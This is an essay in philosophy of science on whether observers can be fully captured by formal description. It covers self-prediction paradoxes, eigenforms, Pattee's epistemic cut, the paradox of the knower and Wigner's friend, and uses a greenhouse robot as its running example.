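### Does an inference device know anything?

One objection to Wolpert's definition is that a device can satisfy it without knowing anything. $X$ and $Y$ can be almost any functions, so the person who chooses them may do the work that the device appears to do. Suppose a camera in the greenhouse stamps each photograph with a random digit. Let $X$ be the digit, let $\Gamma$ be the number of ripe tomatoes, from 0 to 9, and let $Y$ be 1 if the number of ripe tomatoes in the photograph equals the digit. If every tomato is in view, the camera infers the number of ripe tomatoes by Wolpert's definition, even though the counting happens only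 in the definition of $Y$.

One of Wolpert's proofs uses a device that gives the same answer throughout the relevant histories, and each setup forces the world into a condition in which that answer is correct. A broken thermometer that always answers "no" could infer its own temperature in this way. One would put it in a refrigerator before asking whether it is above 30 degrees, and in an oven before asking whether it is at 30 or below.

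The objection is right that inference in Wolpert's sense is not enough for knowledge. Anyone who used the definition to find out what a particular machine knows would have to conclude that the camera has knowledge. But the objection matters much less for the impossibility results, because if two devices cannot meet this weak standard, they cannot meet a stricter one that includes it.

In another respect, however, the standard is very demanding, because the device has to be right in *every* history with the chosen setup. People can know each other well and still sometimes be wrong about each other. Suppose each of two devices is asked at random either whether the other's answer is yes or whether it is no. Half the time they get the same question and can both be right. The other half they get different questions and exactly one is wrong. So on average, at most three quarters of their answers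 can be right. Wolpert's theorem rules out guaranteed mutual prediction but allows predictions that are usually correct. It also applies only to the devices' conclusions about each other, so both might still forecast the weather perfectly.

### What the robot can forecast

The robot can therefore make many correct forecasts about itself. It can forecast anything its forecast doesn't affect, for example that its log will contain 60 more readings in an hour. When the forecast does affect the outcome, the robot can look for a fixed point, as with the 0.6.

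Even the robot whose vent is either open or shut can predict what it will observe *if* it takes a particular action. The forecast "If I open the vent, the thermometer will stay below 30, and if I don't, it will reach 30" is correct whether or not the robot opens the vent. A robot needs this kind of forecast to choose an action, and Baltieri and colleagues define predictive states using such forecasts, which hold future actions fixed. The paradoxes of self-prediction therefore pose little problem for predictive capture in their sense.

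The robot cannot make a correct unconditional yes-or-no forecast if it will then use that forecast to make the opposite happen. Suppose its camera points at its own display, and someone asks it to display "yes" or "no" in answer to the question "Will your camera see the word *no*?" Either answer will be wrong, because the camera will see whichever word the robot displays. Yet if the robot is deterministic and nothing disturbs it, an engineer with its program and a full copy of its memory could predict which word it will display. So the robot's state can be enough to predict its next observation even when the robot cannot announce that prediction correctly.

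## Does the observer's part in an observation put it beyond formal description?

When the robot has to say whether its camera will see the word "no", its answer determines what the camera then sees. Few observations depend on the observer this directly, but all depend on the observer in some way, so a description of the object alone is incomplete. Whether a longer description could include the observer's contribution depends on what that contribution is.

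### Selecting, grouping, disturbing and interpreting

Suppose the engineer wants to know the temperature of a cup of water, which is at 50 degrees. She dips in a thermometer that is at 20 degrees. The water needs 29 times as much heat as the thermometer to warm by one degree, so both end up at 49 degrees, and the display reads "49".

The engineer *selected* what to measure and when. She could have measured the air instead, or waited an hour. The physicist Howard Pattee (2015) points out in *The Physics of Symbols Evolved Before Consciousness* that no law of nature specifies what to measure or when.

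She also *grouped* outcomes, as the greenhouse thermometer does, by using a display that reports whole degrees. In *Notes on an Epistemology for Living Things*, Heinz von Foerster (2003) even claims that "the environment contains no information", because the information in a description depends on what an observer can infer from it.

Her thermometer disturbed the water by cooling it one degree. Fields (2014), in *Building the Observer into the System*, argues that observation always involves some exchange of energy, even in classical physics. He puts the minimum energy needed to acquire and record one bit at $kT\ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At body temperature this is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules. Lifting a grain of rice by a millimetre takes nearly a hundred trillion times as much, which is why classical physicists could treat the observer as detached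 from the world. Many physicists hold that this energy is needed to erase a record rather than to make one, but an observer with a finite memory eventually has to do both.

Finally, the engineer *interpreted* the symbol. She took "49" to mean 49 degrees Celsius, allowed for the cold thermometer, and concluded that the water had been at 50. Pattee calls the relation between a symbol and what it stands for a convention of its interpreter.

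These kinds of dependence can occur separately. If the engineer leaves without looking at the display, she has disturbed the water but interpreted nothing. If she reads the display and later learns that it was in Fahrenheit, she will change her interpretation without affecting the water.

### Observations that survive repetition

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, named by the mathematician Norbert Wiener in a 1948 book. A typical subject is the loop between the robot's thermometer and its vent. Von Foerster called this first-order cybernetics, the cybernetics of observed systems. Second-order cybernetics is the cybernetics of *observing* systems, so whoever studies the loop has to include their own part in it. He thought a third order would add nothing new, because second-order concepts already apply to themselves.

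In a lecture of 1976, von Foerster proposed a mathematical model of such observers. What a creature senses depends on how it moves, and how it moves depends on what it senses. Each round of sensing and moving therefore turns one observation into the next:

$$\text{obs}_{n+1}=\text{COORD}(\text{obs}_n).$$

COORD stands for everything the creature does in one round. If the observations settle down, they approach a value that satisfies

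$$\text{obs}_\infty=\text{COORD}(\text{obs}_\infty).$$

Such a value is a fixed point, and the literature on von Foerster's work calls it an *eigenform*. In *Eigenforms, Interfaces and Holographic Encoding*, Fields, Hoffman and colleagues define an eigenform as an observation that stays the same in the long run under some class of actions.

For example, if someone enters any number into a calculator set to radians and keeps pressing the cosine key, the display settles at 0.739. Starting from 1, it shows 0.540, 0.858, 0.654, 0.793, 0.701 and so on. Starting from 100, it shows 0.862, 0.651, 0.796 and so on. Both sequences reach 0.739 after about twenty presses and stay there. This happens from any start because two presses bring every number into the range from 0.54 to 1, where each further press reduces the gap between any two numbers by at least 15 per cent.

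Von Foerster concluded that what we call objects are "tokens" for stable behaviour. In *Eigenform*, the mathematician Louis Kauffman writes this idea as $O(A)=A$, where the observer $O$ acts on the object $A$ and leaves its form unchanged. A brick wall is such an unchanged form, or eigenform, for a person, who cannot walk through it, but not for a neutrino, a particle that passes through walls.

The calculator makes it look as though the observer creates the object. The starting number disappears, and the final one depends only on the cosine key. But now consider a slow thermometer that moves, each minute, halfway from its last reading $r$ to the air temperature $T$:

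$$r_{n+1}=\frac{r_n+T}{2}.$$

If the air is at 21 degrees and the thermometer starts at 5, it reads 13, 17, 19, 20, 20.5 and so on, approaching 21 from any start. This limit is an eigenform too, but it depends on the air temperature. One of von Foerster's examples, "divide by two and add one", is the same rule with $T=2$. An eigenform does not depend on the first observation, but the world may still affect every round. Kauffman accepts this, since he does not deny that an underlying reality is the source of the objects.

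Some loops never settle on one value. If a key took the cosine and then raised $e$ to that power, repeated presses would leave the display alternating between 0.4643 and 2.4452. The loop has a fixed point near 1.303, but even the smallest error grows with each press. Von Foerster compares this alternation to two people who each produce the other's stable behaviour.

Kauffman nevertheless proves that every process $F$ has a fixed point. He defines $J$ as $F(F(F(\dots)))$, so that adding one more $F$ changes nothing. This gives the fixed point a name but doesn't show that it is one of the possible observations. If $F$ swaps "yes" and "no", for example, $J$ is neither. Kauffman acknowledges that the fixed point may be imaginary, and for this case he suggests adding a third truth value that negation leaves unchanged. Eigenforms therefore don't avoid the diagonal argument.

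Von Foerster also claims that stable observations always take values with gaps between them, even when the starting values vary continuously. The rule "remove any minus sign" is a counterexample, because it leaves every positive number unchanged and there are no gaps between positive numbers. If the claim were true, it might explain why observations lend themselves to symbols, but a stable value need not stand for anything. Rocha (1996) argues in *Eigenbehavior and Symbols* that self-organisation alone is not enough for models of evolving and learning systems, which also need symbols with a meaning and a use.

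### Writing the observer into the description

Von Foerster and Kauffman express the mutual dependence of observer and object in equations, so that dependence cannot by itself defeat formal description. Physicists have long described observer-dependent quantities with reference frames, the standpoints from which observers assign positions and speeds. If a passenger on a train rolls a ball forward at 5 metres per second, and the train is moving at 30, then someone on the platform measures the ball's speed as 35. Neither number is *the* speed of the ball. But if $v$ is the speed measured from the platform and $u$ is the speed of the train, the passenger will measure

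$$v'=v-u.$$

Physicists can fully describe a speed that depends on the observer, as long as they specify which observer. This is also true near the speed of light, where a different formula applies.

One can treat the cup of water in the same way. Let $a$ be the engineer's choice to dip this thermometer into this cup, and let $w$ be the temperature of the water beforehand. Then the water's temperature afterwards, the reading, and what she infers from it are

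$$w'=\frac{29w+20}{30},\qquad o=\text{round}(w'),\qquad i(o)=\frac{30\,o-20}{29}.$$

With $w=50$, these formulas give 49, "49" and 50. The first describes the disturbance, the second the grouping and the third the interpretation. The engineer's selection is her choice of $a$, and the standard model of an agent already has a function, $\lambda$, for the probability of each choice given the agent's history. Describing a real engineer would take far more detail, but we have described all four kinds of dependence with formulas.

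Endophysics is the study of physical systems from the standpoint of an observer inside them. The physicist David Finkelstein suggested the name to the biochemist Otto Rössler. Breuer's theorem and nomic toy theory are studies of this kind. The limits they prove apply to the observer, but the theorist states them in a complete formal description of a small world.

Fields proposes a test of whether a theory places its observer inside the world. Erasing the boundary between the observer and everything else must not change how the world behaves. If it does, the observer has some special power and is still outside the theory.

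The conclusion that formal description fails therefore needs a second premise, that whoever writes the description is a further observer outside it. Fields and colleagues provide some support for this premise. In their model, two agents, Alice and Bob, exchange signals across a boundary. Each receives only the other's signals, so neither can find out where the boundary lies in the whole system. The theorist can say where it lies only by viewing the system from outside.

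But this shows only that Alice cannot *discover* the boundary from her signals. She could still write down a model with two agents and a boundary, as the theorist did, and it might be correct. A description can also include its writer, as a diary does, or its own text, as does a quine (a program that prints its own source code). The premise is more plausible if it concerns the writer's activity, because a sentence about writing a diary does not do the writing.

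### Von Neumann's movable cut

In the best-known account of the observer's place in a description, John von Neumann argued that to describe a measurement we must always divide the world into an observed part and an observing part. The line between them is called the cut.

In the greenhouse example, the cut could go between the air and the thermometer. The physical description would then cover only the air, at 20.6 degrees, and a separate rule would give "21" as the reading for anyone who measures such air in whole degrees. The cut could also go between the display and the engineer's eye. The description would then include the sensor, the voltage and the rounding circuit, and would predict that the display shows "21" when she looks. In a passage that Pattee quotes, von Neumann says that one can push the boundary arbitrarily deep into the observer's body. The predicted reading should be the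 same wherever the cut goes.

Von Neumann nevertheless insisted that the boundary "must be placed somewhere", because otherwise nobody could compare the theory with an experiment. For example, someone has to read a thermometer to test a calculation of the air's future temperature.

People often associate this requirement with quantum mechanics, where the cut raises extra puzzles such as Wigner's friend, in which one physicist describes another's measurement as a physical process. Pattee argues that every testable theory, including Newton's, needs a cut. In *The Physics of Symbols* (2001), he calls the cut "an epistemic necessity, not an ontological condition", meaning that knowledge requires it and that it is not a gap in nature.

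The cut can move, and if we can move it past the eye, physics can describe the eye. This counts against one popular reading, that something in the observer is forever beyond physics. Fields similarly says that an arbitrary cut guarantees that the observer obeys the same laws as everything else. Cartesian frames, a formalism for embedded agents, also allow more than one way to divide the same world into agent and environment.

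### What Pattee thinks a complete description loses

Pattee adopts an argument from von Neumann. The laws of motion describe how a system changes, but not what state it starts in. To predict anything about a system $S$, we need a measuring device $M$ to supply the starting state. Since $M$ is a physical object, we can also apply the laws to it and describe $S$ and $M$ together. But then we need another device, $M'$, to supply the starting state of the combined system. If we include $M'$ too, we need a third.

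Pattee's main conclusion is that once we describe $M$ by the laws of motion, we lose its function as a measuring device. Suppose we had the position and velocity of every particle in the greenhouse thermometer, along with the laws they obey. We could follow the heat into the sensor and the current into the display, but nothing in the equations would mark the number on the display, rather than the warmth of the casing, as the measurement. The equations would be the same if the thermometer were broken, because broken instruments obey the same laws. Pattee applies the same argument to control. If we describe a cell's genes and the proteins they help to build as one system of moving particles, he says, the description no longer shows that the genes *control* anything.

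He does not mean that measuring devices have parts that mathematics cannot describe. In fact, he gives a mathematical account of what allows matter to measure and control, in terms of *non-integrable constraints*. A wheelbarrow illustrates this kind of constraint. Its wheel can roll and turn but cannot slide sideways. If the wheel is at $(x,y)$ and points in the direction $\theta$, then

$$\dot x\sin\theta-\dot y\cos\theta=0,$$

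where the dots mark rates of change. At any moment the wheelbarrow has only two ways to move, yet with enough manoeuvring it can reach every position and face every direction. One therefore can't turn the rule about its motion into a rule about where it may be. Pattee counts latches, switches and enzymes among constraints of this type. They leave alternatives open, and a stored record can select one of them, as the robot's memory determines whether its vent opens. He says that the equations for these constraints are "on the same formal footing" as the laws of motion.

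One objection to this is that if equations describe everything the device does, we could add a definition of measuring and apply it to them. We might say that $M$ measures a quantity if, for every value the quantity could have had, $M$ would have ended up in a matching state. The laws and constraints together determine whether this is true of the thermometer. We could then work out whether it measures, even though this isn't written in the equations, just as anyone can work out an average age from a table of individual ages.

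The simple definition is too broad. The robot's steel frame also gets slightly longer with each degree, so it would count as a thermometer. Requiring that the matching state guide what the system does would exclude the frame, because changing the number in the robot's memory would move the vent, but stretching the frame would not. These facts also follow from the equations. Pattee is therefore right that the laws of motion do not contain the concept of measurement, but this does not rule out a richer formal description that includes it.

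One harder case is a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high. It could be described as measuring the temperature wrongly or as measuring something else correctly. The equations are the same either way, and the right description depends on what the reading is for. Robert Rosen's modelling relation, which separates a formal model from the encoding that connects it to a natural system, raises the same difficulty for models in general.

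### Is it always the same observer who is left out?

Suppose that every description does leave out some observer. It is tempting to conclude that some observer escapes every description, but this does not follow. In every race someone finishes last, yet there need not be anyone who finishes last in every race. In symbols,

$$\forall D\,\exists O\;\text{LeftOut}(O,D)\quad\text{does not imply}\quad\exists O\,\forall D\;\text{LeftOut}(O,D),$$

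where $D$ ranges over descriptions and $O$ over observers.

The regress of measuring devices is a counterexample. The first description covers $S$ but not $M$, the second covers $S$ and $M$ but not $M'$, the third adds $M'$, and so on. Every description leaves out a device, but that device appears in all the later descriptions. The same can happen with just two observers. If the engineer describes everything except herself, and a colleague describes everything except himself, each description leaves out its author, but nobody is missing from both.

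There might still be no *single* description that includes everyone. Anyone who combined the two descriptions would be the writer of the result and so, by the premise, outside it. The stronger conclusion would also follow if only one observer existed, because she would always be the writer. But it would then depend on her being alone. Nothing about her would be indescribable in itself, since a second observer could describe her if he arrived.

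The phrase "the observer" names a role, like "the person in last place". Different people can fill the role on different occasions, and a description can specify who fills it and how. The phrase does not name a hidden individual who is present at every observation, so it does not identify a single thing that is missing each time.

Pattee can accept all of this, because he denies that the cut divides the world into two kinds of thing. His best answer is that a description has to be connected to what it describes, and that adding to the description does not connect them. A perfect simulation of a greenhouse with a robot, a thermometer and an engineer in it would fit any greenhouse that happened to match it, and there might be none. To predict what will happen in a particular greenhouse, someone or something has to measure it and enter the results. The simulated engineer could take measurements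 inside the program, but no one could learn from her readings how warm the real air is. A quine does not help, because although a program can obtain its own text without looking at anything, it can't obtain the temperature that way.

The objection about definitions does not refute this answer, because the answer does not depend on whether "measures" is definable. The point about races does not refute it either, because the answer requires only that each description in use have some user. It is an argument that a string alone cannot capture meaning, and it does not count against the robot's ability to forecast the temperature.

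It does not show that the user has to be conscious, or even separate from the system that holds the symbols. A robot with a working sensor can enter its own measurements. According to Pattee, the first cells already had a cut of this kind, between their genes and the proteins those genes helped to build. Genes specify proteins, and some of those proteins are needed to read the genes, a circle he calls *semantic closure*. The symbols and their reader are then parts of the same cell, although a gene's sequence does nothing without the rest of the cell to read it.

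## Can "I have observed this" be defined in a formal language?

Pattee's best answer was that someone or something has to measure a particular greenhouse before a description can be about it. If a person measures it, they can then say "I have observed this". Hansen and Wolf ask whether a formal language can express everything in that statement.

They start from two features they consider necessary for physics. Physicists look for a formal description of the world, and they treat experience as the final authority on whether a description is right. If someone observes what a theory forbids, the theory is untenable. Physics therefore relies on statements about experience, and those statements might not be formal.

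### The verification function

Suppose the engineer has a theory that the air in the greenhouse never changes by more than two degrees in a minute. To test it, she takes two readings a minute apart. The possible results are pairs such as (21, 22) and (21, 30). Hansen and Wolf write $P^{\text{con}}$ for the set of all sentences that state a possible result of a given experiment. The theory allows some of them and forbids the rest, which form the set $P^{\text{fal}}$. If $P^{\text{fal}}$ were empty, no result of this experiment could count against the theory. In Hansen and Wolf's own example, quantum mechanics forbids getting two different values from the same measurement made twice in a row.

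Anyone who can subtract can see that (21, 30) belongs to $P^{\text{fal}}$. But the theory is in trouble only if somebody has observed that pair. For each observer $O$, Hansen and Wolf therefore introduce a verification function

$$v_O: P^{\text{con}}\to\{\text{true},\text{false}\},$$

where $v_O(p)=\text{true}$ if and only if $O$ has observed $p$. This requires $O$ to consider the apparatus fit for the experiment and to be certain of having obtained $p$. If the engineer remembers breathing on the thermometer before the second reading, she will not count (21, 30) as an observation of the air. For $O$, the theory is false if $v_O(p)$ is true for some $p$ in $P^{\text{fal}}$.

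The set $P^{\text{fal}}$ is the same for everyone, but each observer has their own $v_O$. Hansen and Wolf ask whether we could reduce $v_O$ to symbols and rules, which would make it independent of the observer too. They argue that we probably can't, but say their arguments don't prove it's impossible. They want to show that belief in a single language for the whole truth is only one of several philosophical positions.

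### The argument from the liar

Their first argument extends Tarski's theorem that a consistent language containing arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. A truth predicate would have to obey Schema T, which makes every sentence equivalent to the claim that it is true. The liar sentence, "This sentence is false", would then produce a contradiction.

Hansen and Wolf treat the verification function as a predicate of the same kind. They assume that it belongs to a theory that includes arithmetic, that it obeys Schema T, and that any sentence of the language might arise from observation. A version of the liar paradox then produces a contradiction too.

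They see three ways out:

1. Nature might "miraculously" never present us with the problematic sentences. The language would then be incomplete, because we would have excluded some of its well-formed sentences by assumption.
2. We might have experiences that we cannot describe without contradiction. This would undermine our confidence in experience as an authority.
3. We might stop the language from referring to its own sentences, and define "observed" in a richer metalanguage, as Tarski did for "true". Hansen and Wolf object that this divides language in two before physics has even reached the puzzles of quantum mechanics.

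The third way out has fewer drawbacks than they suggest. The engineer's results are pairs of temperatures, which do not refer to any sentence, so she loses nothing by defining "observed" for them in a second language. Like Tarski's metalanguage, this second language can be just as formal as the first.

### "Observed" does not mean "true"

A more serious problem is that observation doesn't obey Schema T, which would require a sentence to be true if and only if $O$ had observed it. The greenhouse had some temperature last night even if every thermometer was off. The schema holds in at most one direction. If $O$ has observed something, it is true, provided we don't count mistaken readings as observations.

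With only this half, the contradiction disappears. Let $V\langle\phi\rangle$ mean that $O$ has observed $\phi$. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence $S$ with

$$S\leftrightarrow\neg V\langle S\rangle,$$

so $S$ is equivalent to the claim that $O$ has not observed $S$. If $O$ had observed $S$, then $S$ would be true, and $O$ would not have observed it. So $O$ has not observed $S$, and $S$ is true. It is one more truth that $O$ has not observed.

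The assumption that any sentence might arise from observation is also too strong, because logic alone excludes some sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* sets out the logician Alonzo Church's 1945 proof that if there are unknown truths, some truths are unknowable. Suppose that it rained last night and nobody ever knows it. Nobody can know the sentence "It rained last night and nobody ever knows that it did", because anyone who knew its first half would make its second half false. If we replace "knows" with "observes", the same reasoning shows that nobody can correctly observe that it rained last night and that nobody ever observes it.

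For a robot, we can even write down a verification function of a simple kind. Suppose its log is a list of code numbers of sentences, currently 3, 8 and 21. Then the formula

$$n=3\ \lor\ n=8\ \lor\ n=21$$

defines "sentence $n$ is in the log" in the language of arithmetic. If the code of the corresponding sentence $S$ is not in the log, $S$ is true. If it is in the log, $S$ is false and the log contains an error. Neither case is contradictory.

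This formula leaves out the requirement that the observer consider the apparatus fit. *Algorithmic measurement procedures* (2019) shows, with an argument modelled on the halting problem, that no procedure can verify in every case whether a quantity is measured. But an engineer checking one thermometer doesn't need a procedure that works for every instrument.

### The paradox of the knower

An engineer who has observed (21, 30) will also conclude that her theory is false and say that she *knows* it is false. Assumptions about knowledge that are weaker than Schema T still lead to a contradiction. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the argument in 1960 as the paradox of the knower. In everyday language, it concerns the statement "We know that this statement is false".

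The derivation in de Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria*, uses a sentence $D$ that the diagonal lemma supplies. Let $K\langle\phi\rangle$ mean that the engineer knows $\phi$. Then

$$D\leftrightarrow K\langle\neg D\rangle.$$

The argument needs three assumptions:

- $E_1$: if the engineer knows that $D$ is false, then $D$ is false.
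- $E_2$: the engineer knows $E_1$.
- $E_3$: if $\neg D$ follows from $E_1$, and the engineer knows $E_1$, then she knows $\neg D$.

The contradiction takes four steps:

1. Assume $E_1$. If $D$ were true, the engineer would know $\neg D$, so by $E_1$ $D$ would be false. Therefore $D$ is false, and $\neg D$ follows from $E_1$.
2. By $E_2$, the engineer knows $E_1$, so by $E_3$ she knows $\neg D$.
3. $D$ is equivalent to her knowing $\neg D$, so $D$ is true.
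4. $D$ is therefore both true and false.

The argument requires only that nobody knows a falsehood about $D$, that the engineer realises this, and that she knows the conclusion of a short proof from that fact. She doesn't have to know every truth. *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* describes this result, and a similar one about necessity that Montague published in 1963, as generalisations of Tarski's theorem.

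The philosopher Patrick Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* (1993), shows that we can weaken $E_2$ further. His version uses the harmless sentence $S$ from before, with "knows" in place of "has observed", so that $S\leftrightarrow\neg K\langle S\rangle$. As before, $S$ follows from the principle that nobody knows a falsehood. If the engineer's formal system includes that principle, it proves $S$, so $S$ follows from anything, including "21 = 21". She knows that 21 = 21, so if she also knows whatever follows from what she knows, she knows $S$. But then $S$ is false, even though the system proves it.

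The same sentence causes no contradiction when it is about observation, because we do not observe everything that follows from what we observe. If a display shows "391", it follows that the display shows the product of 17 and 23, but someone can read the display without observing that. So the paradox of the knower restricts how a formal language can treat what an observer infers, but it does not show that the language cannot define what the observer has observed.

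### Levels and operators

One reply is to separate languages into levels. Brian Skyrms starts with a language that has no word for "provable". The next language can apply the word to sentences of the first, a third can apply it to sentences of the second, and so on. If we read "provable" as "known", no level contains a sentence like $D$. De Vos and colleagues judge this reply by criteria from the philosopher Susan Haack, who asks for a consistent theory that gives an independent reason for rejecting whatever it rejects and keeps harmless reasoning. They find Skyrms's system consistent but too restrictive, because it also excludes harmless sentences that are equivalent to their own unprovability. They also find no independent reason for excluding sentences like $D$.

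C. Anthony Anderson allows self-reference and instead divides knowledge into levels, with predicates $K_0$, $K_1$, $K_2$ and so on. Nobody knows a falsehood at any level, but the engineer knows this fact about level 0 only at level 1. Now let $D$ be equivalent to $K_0\langle\neg D\rangle$. The argument shows that $D$ is false, and by understanding the proof she comes to know this at level 1. There is no contradiction, because $D$ would be true only if she knew $\neg D$ at level 0. The drawback is that no predicate in the series simply means "knows".

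Another reply is to make knowledge an operator instead of a predicate. A predicate applies to the name or code number of a sentence, but an operator attaches to the sentence itself, as "not" does. The diagonal lemma produces sentences about code numbers, so it cannot place a sentence inside an ordinary operator. The logician Thomas Bolander explains that predicates usually let us say more than operators, and that this extra expressive power can lead to paradox (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection* (2014)).

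Hansen and Wolf need some of that expressive power because, on their account, a theory is false for $O$ if $O$ has observed *some* sentence in $P^{\text{fal}}$. With 126 possible readings, the engineer's experiment has only 15,876 possible pairs, so an operator is enough. We could write "$O$ has observed that the readings were 21 and 30, or $O$ has observed that they were 21 and 31", and so on through the forbidden pairs. For an infinite set of results, we would need a variable that ranges over sentences.

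Operators can also fall into paradox when we give them more expressive power. Grim builds a system with variables for sentences, in which formulas serve as codes for other formulas. An operator that applies to these codes falls into the paradox, whereas one that applies directly to the sentences can remain consistent. In *Languages with Self-Reference II*, Perlis similarly finds that logics with operators are no safer from paradox than logics with predicates once both have the same means of self-reference. Bolander's thesis on agents that reason about themselves (*Logiske teorier for introspektive agenter*) represents the dependencies between sentences as graphs. In such a graph, $D$ would depend on itself, but the report "(21, 30)" would not depend on any other sentence.

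A third reply rejects $E_3$. Maitzen (1998), in *The knower paradox and epistemic closure*, argues that the paradox refutes even the most widely accepted general principles on which we know whatever follows from what we know. There are independent reasons to doubt such principles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student who correctly guesses that a step in a proof is valid has proved the theorem but does not know that it is true. But the proof of $\neg D$ is only a few lines long, and it is hard to see what else an engineer who had followed every line would need in order to know $\neg D$.

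All these replies restrict a formal language or the principles in it, and the result is still formal. The case against formalising "I have observed this" therefore depends on Hansen and Wolf's second argument, which is about what the words mean.

### Meaning and experience

Hansen and Wolf argue that meaning and accounts of experience depend on each other, so neither can be the foundation for the other. This argument applies to ordinary as well as formal languages.

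The argument begins with W. V. Quine's view that experience tests whole systems of belief and never a single statement. If the robot logs 45 degrees on a winter night, the engineer can give up her theory of the greenhouse, but she can also blame the sensor or the software. If we also assume that a statement's meaning is what would confirm it, then no statement has a meaning on its own, and we cannot match "I have observed 45" with a fixed piece of experience.

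The circle comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of how children learn their first words. A child who has no language yet cannot ask for a definition, so adults have to train the child. The training works only if the child can observe what is going on. Words therefore depend on observation for their meaning, but describing an observation requires words that already have meaning.

Some philosophers tried to break this circle with basic sentences that report sensations directly. Wilfrid Sellars objected that these sensations would have to occur without any learning and also be knowledge, such as the knowledge that something is red. These requirements are incompatible, because a person must learn the concept of red before they can know *that* something is red.

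Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The track does not refer to Churchill, so resemblance is not enough for reference. It is not necessary either, since the word "Churchill" looks nothing like him. Putnam asked why a thought should be able to represent anything by itself if a line in the sand cannot. Hansen and Wolf conclude that there is probably no privileged language in which to express the verification function. They deny that there is a truth entirely independent of what we create, but not that there is a world independent of us.

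These considerations count against semantic capture, because they suggest that a string cannot fix its own meaning. They are much weaker evidence that no string can *describe* an observation fully. Neither Celsius nor Fahrenheit is privileged, yet either can record the temperature. If the meaning of "45" depends on a whole system of beliefs and practices, a fuller description could include that system and still be a string, though an enormous one. Circular dependence does not make learning or description impossible either. Children gradually learn words as they learn to report what they see, and a theory of learning can describe both changes together.

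### Wigner's friend

Hansen and Wolf apply their distinction to a thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner. A friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle that can give the result 0 or 1. The particle starts in the state

$$\frac{|0\rangle+|1\rangle}{\sqrt2},$$

in which each result has probability one half. The friend presumably sees one definite result. But Wigner, outside, can treat the friend's memory as another quantum system. If he applies the usual law of motion to the whole sealed laboratory, the particle and the memory end up in the joint state

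$$\frac{|0\rangle|0\rangle+|1\rangle|1\rangle}{\sqrt2}.$$

This state contains both results, each paired with a matching memory, without singling out either. It therefore seems to conflict with the friend's statement "I have observed a definite result".

Hansen and Wolf reply that the conflict arises only if we equate "the friend has observed 0" with "the friend's memory is in the state $|0\rangle$". Physicists use "measurement" both for an interaction between two systems and for an experience that someone can report. Quantum mechanics describes the interaction, but Hansen and Wolf doubt that this description covers everything in the friend's account of the experience. They therefore call the measurement problem "a semantic confusion".

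The philosopher Tim Maudlin states the measurement problem as a conflict between three claims: the quantum state completely describes a system, it always changes according to a linear law, and measurements have definite results. Hansen and Wolf object that Maudlin defines a definite result as a definite state of the measuring device. They argue that someone may be able to say "I have observed up and not down" even if the formalism doesn't assign the device a state that is exclusively "up". *No master (key) No (measurement) problem* (2019) attributes the conflict to the claim of completeness, which assumes that a measurement exhaustively describes an observation.

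Their distinction blocks the contradiction but leaves an experimental question open. In principle, Wigner could test whether the particle and his friend are in the joint state above. If they are, the test gives "yes" with probability 1. If the friend's measurement has objectively removed one of the two possibilities (objective collapse), the test gives "yes" with probability 1/2. Clarifying the word "measurement" can't settle which of these is the case, but Hansen and Wolf agree that the experiment could.

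They do offer an argument against objective collapse. Wigner could check *that* his friend's memory has recorded something without learning *what*. If making such a record caused a collapse, every interaction of the same form should cause one, and quantum mechanics as we know it would fail. A defender of collapse can reply that collapse depends on the size of the system. In GRW, the best-known collapse theory, a single particle almost never collapses, but an object made of very many particles collapses almost at once.

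A physicist may also feel that anyone who rejects completeness should say what to add to the quantum state, if it leaves out what the friend observed. Some interpretations add definite positions for all particles. Hansen and Wolf add nothing, because they think the demand for an exhaustive description is mistaken. The later *Wigner's Isolated Friend* (2019) goes further and concludes that whether there is a problem at all is a matter of interpretation.

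### Giving the observer a symbol

Hansen and Wolf make a similar objection to Breuer's theorem about observers who measure a system that contains them. Breuer replaces each proposition about a system with the set of states in which it is true. But a theory has no states in which a result it forbids is true, so every forbidden result corresponds to the same empty set. In the engineer's theory, (21, 30) and (30, 21) would be indistinguishable. But she can observe one without the other, and she needs to say which one refuted her theory.

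The objection shows that we should not reduce the language of results to the language of states, but we can keep both in one larger formal language, and Hansen and Wolf see little wrong with that. Breuer's proof also remains valid as mathematics, because it needs only two total states in which the observer's state is the same. Hansen and Wolf dispute whether being in a state amounts to having observed something.

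For the same reason, they reject Müller's interchangeable use of "experience", "observation" and "state of the observer". They say that someone who measures an observer can say something about him but will not necessarily reproduce the observer's own account of what he saw.

A defender of symbolic states could answer that Müller's words are harmless as long as the theory only has to give the chances of the observer's next state. That answer protects predictive capture but not his stronger postulate that the state determines everything there is to say about the agent, which would have to include what the agent means by "21".

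One could defend that postulate by distinguishing between determining an account and expressing it. Suppose that a complete description of the engineer, her history and the people who taught her to speak fixes everything she would say about the thermometer and what she would mean by it. The description would then determine her account even if nobody could translate the description into the account. Hansen and Wolf's arguments make such a translation look unlikely, but they do not show that two observers could match in all these respects and still give different accounts. However, this defence needs more than the observer's own state, because the description includes her teachers.

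The defender also has to explain how a formal state could include the judgement that an apparatus is fit. A robot could carry two thermometers and log a reading only if they agree to within a degree. Hansen and Wolf could ask who judged that this test was good. But the engineer's own checks also stop somewhere, perhaps when she trusts her eyes. If her trust can give an observation authority without a further check, we need a reason why the robot's test cannot.

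## Who decides what the symbols in a model stand for?

For a robot's "21" to be about a greenhouse, someone has to judge whether the thermometer is fit for the experiment, choose the alphabet of possible readings, divide a continuous range of temperatures among them, work out what the model's results imply for the real air, and decide whether the model matches the air. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen arranged these jobs in a diagram called the modelling relation.

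### Rosen's modelling relation

The diagram, as *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) sets it out, connects a natural system $N$ with a formal system $F$ by four arrows:

- *Causality* leads from one state of $N$ to a later one.
- *Encoding* leads from $N$ to $F$, usually through measurement.
- *Inference* leads from one expression in $F$ to another.
- *Decoding* leads from $F$ back to $N$, and turns a result into a prediction.

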